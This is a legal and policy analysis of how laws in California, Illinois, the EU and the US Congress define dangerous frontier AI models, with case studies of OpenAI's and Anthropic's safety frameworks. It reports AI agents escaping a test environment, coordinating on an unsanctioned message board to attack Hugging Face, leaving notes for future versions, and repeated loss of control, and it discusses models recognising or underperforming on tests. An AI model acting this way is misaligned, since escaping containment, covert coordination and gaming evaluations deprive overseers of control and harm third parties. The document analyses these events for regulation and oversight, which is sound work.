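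OpenAI's strongest argument is that the safeguards are meant to protect against a model that pursues its own ends, and a model that cannot work alone for long has little chance of doing serious damage that way. This is a sensible reason to write the rule as OpenAI says it intended, but a weaker reason to read an autonomy condition into a published text that, as Nolan describes it, linked the safeguards to the cyber rating. OpenAI could also invoke the principle that led a court to cancel General Electric's fine, under which a company must be able to identify a requirement before the government can punish it for a violation. But that principle protects companies from unclear rules written by an agency, and would be hard to use against a rule the company wrote itself.

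The state would probably have had the better case on the wording. The precautionary rating makes the result less certain. OpenAI could argue that the safeguards apply only to models that actually have High capability, and it had found only that it could not rule this out. A judge might also hesitate to penalise a company for being cautious, since other developers would then wait for proof before applying a rating. But OpenAI had announced that treating the model as High activated the associated safeguards, so it would have struggled to argue that a precautionary rating exempted it from one of them.

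If the note in the system card changed the framework, rather than only explaining what the text had always meant, OpenAI had to publish a modified version with its reasons. A company that wants to weaken a commitment quietly will therefore prefer to call the change a clarification. A court could discourage this by asking whether anyone outside the company had understood the text that way before.

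### The Hugging Face break-in

Five months later, the higher level in OpenAI's framework became the issue. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger, unreleased model. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

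Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as paraphrased by Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

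Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also thought the definition was met on a plain reading, because the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

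A court would have found the definition hard to apply, even with a real attack to examine instead of a test. Johnston himself pointed to the phrase "of all severity levels". The framework may require a model to find the most serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the Hugging Face attack involved any. The models also broke into only a few systems that week, and part of the attack relied on stolen credentials, an old technique, so it was not obvious that the strategy counted as new.

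The definition also refers to what "a model" can do. In its August 2026 investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A judge would have to decide whether something that only hundreds of cooperating copies can do counts as a capability of the model. It probably should, because OpenAI or anyone who stole the model could run hundreds of copies, but the framework's wording, as Nolan reports it, does not settle the question.

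The defences are the hardest part. Escaping from OpenAI's test environment is strong evidence that the models could defeat a well-defended target if the environment was secure, but weaker evidence if it was badly built. A developer could therefore avoid a finding that its model was Critical by showing that its own security had been poor.

OpenAI's February reading of its framework also became a problem in July. The company had argued that a High cyber rating requires misalignment safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy. It was treating GPT-5.6 as High, and the models had then operated by themselves for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI might answer that it did not know about the autonomy until the attack, but a company that makes a duty depend on an ability it has no good test for should not gain much from its own uncertainty.

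### Why California sued under older laws

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

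The state can win on these claims without proving that any model crossed a capability threshold. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to prove that the public was likely to be deceived, whatever the company intended. A nuisance claim concerns the danger a company's conduct creates. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes built before 1951, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta's case also emphasises what OpenAI knew. The complaint cites the models' "advanced cyber capabilities" as a reason OpenAI should have taken more care.

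A claim that OpenAI should have stopped development under its own framework would have been harder to prove than the one Bonta chose, because the state would have had to prove that the models were Critical while also arguing that the environment they escaped from was "flawed and exploitable". Under Bonta's theory, a weak test environment helps the state's case.

Bonta may have had other reasons for choosing the older laws. The part of SB 53 that the attorney general enforces provides only for civil penalties, so it would not obviously let him seek changes to OpenAI's testing. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is also reportable, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

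The Unfair Competition Law may also lead to larger penalties than SB 53, despite a much lower maximum of $2,500 per violation, because courts can count each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court instead counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be $200,000, less than a single serious breach of SB 53 could cost.

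SB 53 could still be relevant to the suit, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. LawAI expects California to enforce AB 2013, its law on training data, in this way. But even with a major incident and a company framework that critics said the company had broken, the state sued under laws that do not require a court to measure a model.

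OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. The first point has some support, because Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began the nonprofits' suit against five developers, also refers to a false tip that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police. If other companies have the same problem, that may affect who else the state should sue, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI's own promises were misleading.

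### Who can check a company's finding?

Outsiders usually rely on the company that set a threshold to tell them whether a model has reached it. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers records of earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, its procedures for testing them safely, and the notes one model apparently left for future versions of itself. OpenAI can preserve these records without disclosing them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In the lawsuit, a judge can order the company to produce the rest.

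Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research raises the same difficulty, although here the company said the threshold had been met. Its safety policy applies the threshold if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic made the announcement in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. It relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models.

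Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

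Few people would have a reason to dispute Anthropic's announcement, since it increases the company's own obligations. A critic would do better to argue that it came too late. If AI had already doubled the rate of improvement, the "observed" part of the test was arguably met earlier, and the policy's requirements should have applied sooner. Anthropic could answer that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are only part of research. The redacted evidence might show who is right, but METR can't publish it and nobody else has seen it.

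An expectation is even harder to contest than an observation, because a rival expert can rerun a test on an existing model but cannot test models that do not exist yet. A threshold based on expectation does let the company act before the danger arrives, which matters for a capability that could grow quickly. A court could still ask whether the forecast was honest and had a reasonable basis, much as it reviews an agency's prediction, but it could not determine whether the forecast was correct.

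Outsiders have four main legal routes, and each is narrow:

- Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.
- Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law, but since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let an organisation meet this test with resources it had diverted to respond to the practice.
- Investors can sue over a false statement in the filing for a share offering without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A forecast counts as an opinion, though, so they would generally have to show that the company did not believe it, or left out facts about its basis that made it misleading.
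- Employees can report their concerns, and SB 53 protects some of them when they do.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically violate SB 53, even if that policy contained the stricter promise. A misleading public statement about the policy could still lead to a deception claim.

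### Should companies write the thresholds?

Developers know more than legislators about what their models can do and which tests are no longer useful. During normal release preparation for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added scenarios to its cyber range and repaired a flawed one. A legislature would have needed months to make the same changes, and Congress might have needed years. A company would also find it harder to challenge its own thresholds as vague, because it can't easily claim not to understand text it wrote.

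The main objection is that the law rewards vague wording. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is specific, so critics could cite it within days of the Hugging Face attack. A developer that had promised only to "review the situation" would have had nothing to answer for. Once frameworks became enforceable, developers risked penalties of up to $1 million for breaking precise commitments and almost none for vague ones. Johnston described the Act's minimum requirement as "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honest communication about it.

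Companies also have competitive reasons to weaken their commitments. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes and justifies it. Competition can also make a company welcome regulation. OpenAI publicly supported SB 53 in August 2026, a month after the attack, to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert told Fortune (2026) that this could also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

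Companies can also define the same danger differently. OpenAI sets its High level for AI self-improvement at the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. The same model could cross the first threshold but not the second, so the legal obligations it triggers would depend on which company built it. A ruling on one company's wording would be of little use in a case about another's.

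Self-written thresholds are a reasonable way to get companies to commit to something while the tests are still changing, but they work badly as a limit on the most dangerous models, because the state can enforce only what the company has agreed to. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether a safeguard applied at all, not whether it was strong enough, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer.

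### Auditors from 2028

Illinois's annual audits will let someone outside the company examine the evidence. In July 2026, Morrison Foerster described the audit requirement as the first in any state. An auditor could ask for the records that outsiders lacked in both disputes, such as the basis for OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex had no long-range autonomy. The auditor could also ask the company what an unclear phrase means before an incident occurs. If the company gave a different answer afterward, the audit would be useful evidence for a court.

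Annual audits are slow compared with the rate of model releases. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol came out about five months apart, so an auditor would often be examining a model that the company had already replaced. Auditors may also be less independent if developers choose and pay them, as companies do for financial audits, because an auditor who interprets a framework strictly may lose the client.

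An AI auditor in Illinois would have to rely largely on the developer's own framework, whereas financial auditors apply accounting standards that their clients did not write. If a framework promised safeguards only "where appropriate", the developer could apply none, explain why it thought none were appropriate, and receive a clean report.

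## How does European Union law handle the question?

In the European Union, a public regulator decides which models face the strictest rules, though companies still write much of the detail. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can make a developer restrict or recall a model, but developers don't need its permission to release one.

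### How a model comes under the rules

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, so whether a model qualifies depends on how it compares with the leading models.

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. This presumption is rebuttable, so it holds unless the affected party proves otherwise.

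A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Companies allocate computing power before they train, so under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate the amount before the main training run. The notice may therefore be due before training ends.

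Article 52 lets the developer argue, when it submits the notice, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof and can rely on actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission asks whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and gives more weight to compute the further a model is over the threshold. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has a much better chance of succeeding than the developer of one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. Safeguards do not count, just as they did not under Executive Order 14110. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and let it reply, but the duties apply in the meantime.

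The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a popular model could qualify without being one of the most capable. Six months after designation, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but the developer must give new reasons.

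The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks by adopting a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is much easier than amending the Act. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026.

### A bar that rivals can move

Because the definition is relative, a model's legal position can change when a competitor releases a better one. Suppose a model scores 60 on a general test in January 2026, when the best model scores 62. A year later, the best score is 85, and a second company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that also scores 60. The second company has a good argument that its model is not among the most advanced, because the Commission makes the comparison at the time of notification.

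The first company has no obvious way to end its duties under the Act. The Act lets a developer present its arguments with the notification, and the reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. The company could argue in court that its model no longer meets the definition, but until it won, the developers of two equally capable models would have different duties.

The word "recorded" also leaves it unclear whether unreleased models count. Leading companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released, and if those count, an outside developer cannot know the threshold.

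Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, praises the relative definition because it can keep the regulated group small while compute spreads. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. That is a good reason to use a relative definition for duties that only the largest companies can afford, but a poor reason to use one for a specific danger. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be no safer if nineteen other models could do the same.

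A relative definition also needs an agreed way to rank models. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining the scores on several general benchmarks, weighting each by a statistical method that finds the pattern behind most of the differences between models. The regulator would then choose a reference model, whose combined score would become the threshold. They also recommend updating the method every six months and taking steps against companies that deliberately underperform.

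This would give a court something to check, but choosing the reference model would still be a policy judgement. The tests can also become less useful as models improve, because when most models score close to 100% on a test, a model well behind the leaders seems to match them. One test the study suggests is HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that leading models had nearly mastered before the study appeared.

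### Can a developer know its status in advance?

A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations knows that it must notify the Commission, and it can comply while it waits to learn whether a rebuttal will succeed. Obligations are less clear below the threshold, because a small model trained to imitate a large one could match the most advanced models and so meet the definition. The Commission reduces this uncertainty in its guidelines. It treats only the compute thresholds as triggers for notification until it adopts other benchmarks, and a developer whose model it designates under Annex XIII has the resulting duties only from the day it is told.

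Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so EU law has much the same gap as California's.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It covers what developers must do once the rules apply. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other developers have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Code requires a safety framework that covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies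 set their own risk levels, as under SB 53, but the Code requires those levels to be measurable and defined by capability. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" would therefore be riskier in Europe than in California.

Neither document binds the courts. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What European courts would check

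The nearest European equivalent of the vagueness doctrine is the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and obligations. In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), Belgium complained that a regulation exempting some employment subsidies from advance approval was unclear. The Court of Justice accepted that legal rules always involve some uncertainty. It asked whether the text was so ambiguous that Belgium could not resolve its doubts with sufficient certainty, and ruled against Belgium.

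The AI Act would probably pass that test for models above the compute threshold, since a developer can calculate a model's training compute and ask the Commission about the rest. A company would have a stronger case against a Commission fine for failing to realise that a model below the threshold matched the most advanced models.

European judges decide for themselves what a law means, but they give the Commission some latitude on complex economic and technical assessments, which they review for "manifest error". The leading case is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of carton packaging, had bought Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines.

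In *Tetra Laval*, the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that annulled the Commission's prohibition of a merger. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. Predictions need particular care because several chains of cause and effect may be possible. The Commission would face the same questions if it relied on a forecast of what criminals could do with a model. This review resembles the American "arbitrary and capricious" standard but is less deferential about predictions than *Baltimore Gas*.

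*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) likens the compute threshold to the 45 million monthly users that bring an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Digital Markets Act is a closer precedent because it presumes that a company above certain financial and user numbers is a "gatekeeper" but lets the company rebut the presumption. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its market value came mostly from China and that it was challenging established platforms. In 2024 the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the challenge, holding that a company must call the presumption into question with a high degree of plausibility. ByteDance appealed. An AI developer with one favourable benchmark would probably not meet that standard.

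Courts have fuller power over the amount of a fine. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101 of the Act, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, replacing the Commission's view of the right amount with their own. They still apply the ordinary standard of review when they decide whether the company broke the law.

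### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In its first formal requests for information, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use.

The Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes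 loom* that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Failure to report an incident may be the easiest breach to prove. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape that did little damage might not count, even if it revealed an alarming ability.

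The main legal obstacle is the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8), as quoted in an analysis by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore does not cover the escapes, because they happened during tests.

The Commission replies that a developer's duties cover a model's entire life, from the start of its main training run. The notification rule supports this, because it can require a notice before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather reliable data. This seems to fit a model running on the internet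 outside its developer's control, except that the developer could answer that it never meant to run a trial.

The Commission's case looks strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming OpenAI had already released it in the EU when the Hugging Face attack began. It is weaker for the unreleased model involved in the attack. The guidelines treat a company's later work on a model as part of that model's life, so the answer could depend on whether OpenAI built the unreleased model from one already on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers against a model that is still being tested.

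### The American comparison

The European design avoids much of the vagueness problem that threatens S. 5493. A company can tell from a numerical threshold that it has to act, and the imprecise phrase "most advanced" usually matters only if the company tries to rebut the presumption or the Commission designates a smaller model. The penalties are also milder, since nobody faces prison for misjudging a model's rank.

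The parties will still dispute test results, but in the rebuttal, where the developer has to prove that its model is weaker than the most advanced models. Weak results are easy to produce, so the Commission will need to examine the developer's methods or run its own tests. Putting the burden of proof on the developer does settle the close cases. If the evidence leaves it about as likely as not that the model matches the most advanced ones, the presumption stands. In an American civil penalty suit, where the government normally has to prove its case, the government would lose on the same evidence.

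Congress could copy this design in a civil law. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld presumptions that helped coal miners with lung disease claim compensation, because the facts the miners proved had a rational connection to the facts the law presumed. A criminal law could not use the design in the same way, because under *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) a presumption may not relieve prosecutors of proving an element of the crime. If the crime required a dangerous capability, prosecutors could offer training compute as evidence of it, but the jury would still have to find the capability beyond reasonable doubt.

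## How could a definition be written so that courts can apply it?

A legislature can spare courts these disputes by leaving capabilities out of the law. It can regulate by training compute or company size, or it can make developers liable for the harm their models cause. All three approaches have able defenders, so a drafter needs a reason to define capabilities at all.

### Compute as the trigger

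*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on the California experts' draft, argues that training compute is the best first filter available. Training runs differ so much in size that a developer can usually tell whether its model crosses the threshold, and the threshold is hard to evade. Critics object that a model also does better when it uses more compute to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Arnold and Bernardo reply that when two models use the same amount of compute to answer, the one trained with more compute tends to do better.

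The link between training compute and ability has weakened. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, than on the post-training that follows. New "reasoning" methods then made post-training far more effective. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. If a model took 10²⁶ operations of pretraining and 10²⁴ of post-training, a rival using the new methods could match it with 10²⁵ of pretraining and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in total, far below the state threshold.

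Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better at many tasks, including coding. It expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because post-training could not keep growing so fast. Even a temporary break in the pattern matters to a court, because models released during it stay in use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that if scale stops being the main route to ability, more companies will reach the frontier in ways that regulators are not watching.

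Lawyers will also argue about which compute to count. Developers restart failed runs, abandon experimental branches and use one model to write training data for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute, because a rule that counted only the final run would let developers leave out large parts of the work. If a final run takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations, the abandoned branches 2 × 10²⁵ and the generated training data 3 × 10²⁵, the final run alone is 30% below the state threshold, but the total is 20% above it.

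A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives projections for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528 notable models above 10²⁶ operations, excluding fine-tuned versions. A court can therefore easily use compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, but not to determine which of them are dangerous.

### Regulating the company

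Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

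This approach removes several of the hardest questions in earlier sections. No court has to decide whether a fine-tuned version is a "new" model, since the company must report any major new capability at regular intervals. The law can also cover dangers that are not features of a model, such as a saboteur on the staff or a stolen training method. It also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous abilities, as a statute would if it applied only once they found one.

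Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but say courts already know how to look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They concede that they have no very good answer to a second objection, that if dangerous abilities spread to small developers, a law for large ones will miss them.

The $1 billion clause also still contains capability wording, because the research that counts toward the total must aim at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spent heavily on AI for protein design or self-driving cars could dispute whether that was its aim. This would be easier to settle than a dispute about a finished model's capabilities, because budgets and planning documents would show what the company was trying to do.

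The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, combines the two approaches. A "large frontier developer" must have trained a model above the compute threshold, had revenue above $50 million over the previous 36 months, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. SB 53's main duties would not reach a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. The spending test improves on SB 53, but the revenue test would still exempt that laboratory.

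The bill also shows how easily a drafter can repeat the mistake that freed Gibbs. Its definitions are numbered, but other provisions refer to them by letter, so the provision that allows changes to the compute threshold cites a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A judge could probably work out that "l", the twelfth letter, means the twelfth definition, but Congress would do better to correct the reference.

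### Paying for harm

A legislature has the least to define when it relies on liability law. After an attack, a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care and, if not, whether its carelessness contributed to the damage, as it would in a case about a faulty boiler. The court has evidence about an actual victim and attacker, usually including the conversation logs. Because no statute has to describe the danger in advance, the law also covers harms that legislators didn't foresee.

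The incentive fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion considers releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. It will spend too little on safety, even if courts never make a mistake. A legislature could require insurance, as Congress does for nuclear power stations, but insurers would then have to estimate what the model could do before setting a premium, and they would do this in private contracts without a public definition.

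These alternatives suggest a narrower use for capability definitions. Compute can determine who has to test, company size can determine who needs a full safety programme, and liability can compensate victims, but none of them can determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it might be reasonable to regulate a developer whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, provided that legislators write the trigger cautiously.

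### Precise rules, flexible standards and proxies that drift

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from a standard, such as "drive safely". Drivers can check whether they are following the rule by looking at the speedometer, but the rule prohibits safe driving at 56 on an empty road and permits dangerous driving at 50 in fog. The standard gives the right result in both cases, but drivers have to guess how a judge will apply it.

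In 1992 the law professor Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. Writing a rule takes work, while a standard leaves that work to the parties and the court. Rules are therefore worth writing for conduct that happens often, such as driving. Only a few companies release frontier models, and each model differs from the last, which favours a standard. But severe penalties favour a rule, because of the vagueness doctrine.

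A rule usually relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the legislature cares about. Proxies go wrong when the two come apart. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects examples from earlier technologies:

- In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit, so it never counted as being in orbit.
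- A 1992 law charged royalties on digital music recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When portable MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law did not cover them, although it saw that its ruling would gut the Act.
- Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal and replace it.

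The first two rules were too narrow and the third too broad. A compute threshold can become too narrow and too broad at once, as the MTOPS limits nearly did. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this a problem of nested proxies, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. A benchmark score is also a proxy, though one step closer to risk than compute.

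The Institute for Law & AI recommends reviewing a rule often and stating its purpose in the text, so that judges and officials do not mistake the proxy for the goal. But the institute acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality. Standards, on the other hand, can be too broad. A literal reading of the federal ban on using a computer "without authorization" would make it a crime to share a password with a spouse, and prosecutors charged several people on theories nearly as broad before courts narrowed the law.

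A statute can combine a standard with a rule. The legislature describes the danger, and an agency sets a test for it. The test result can then create a presumption, which the side it goes against may challenge by relying on the statute's description. If the test no longer tracks the danger, a developer or the agency can show this in a case without waiting for an amendment. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, with compute as the test and "most advanced" as the standard.

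### Tests that products learn to pass

Companies can also tailor their conduct to a published test. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) describes one likely result as "boundary compliance", in which a firm's conduct settles within a small margin of the legal line. It also predicts a cycle in which the regulator moves the line and firms adjust. These are hypotheses, but Nvidia's H20 chip fits them well, since it scored only 1.3% below the export limit.

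Staying just within a legal limit is allowed, but cheating on the test is a different problem, and car regulators have the most experience with it. The US emissions test runs a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds, so engineers can write software that recognises the test. Federal rules therefore prohibit a "defeat device", a design feature that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. The definition has exceptions, including one for protecting the engine from damage.

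Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory tests by checking the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

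A court can apply the defeat device rule by comparing two measurements, without proof of what the engineers were thinking. The EPA's rules also let it test a car under any conditions that drivers could reasonably meet, so the manufacturer cannot know every test in advance. An agency regulating AI could do the same by publishing the method and the pass mark while keeping some tasks secret. It could then compare scores on the public and secret tasks, and test the version that customers receive.

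Two features of AI complicate the comparison with cars. A car's software detects a test only because someone programmed it to, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A ban on designing such behaviour would miss that case, so the law should also forbid developers to hide the behaviour. A model may also do worse in a test than in use for innocent reasons, such as an unfamiliar agent scaffold, so a duty to tell the agency about the gap is better than a flat prohibition. Exceptions need particular care, because manufacturers will argue for wide ones. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a European exception for protecting engines covered sudden damage but not ordinary clogging.

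### Rebuilding the clause

The sample clause from the first section covered "a model capable of causing serious harm through cyberattack". Its first defect is that developers cannot tell whether it requires anything of them. A compute threshold fixes this if crossing it triggers only a duty to test and report, so that a company that crosses it by accident faces no heavier burden. A court can then decide from records whether the duty applied.

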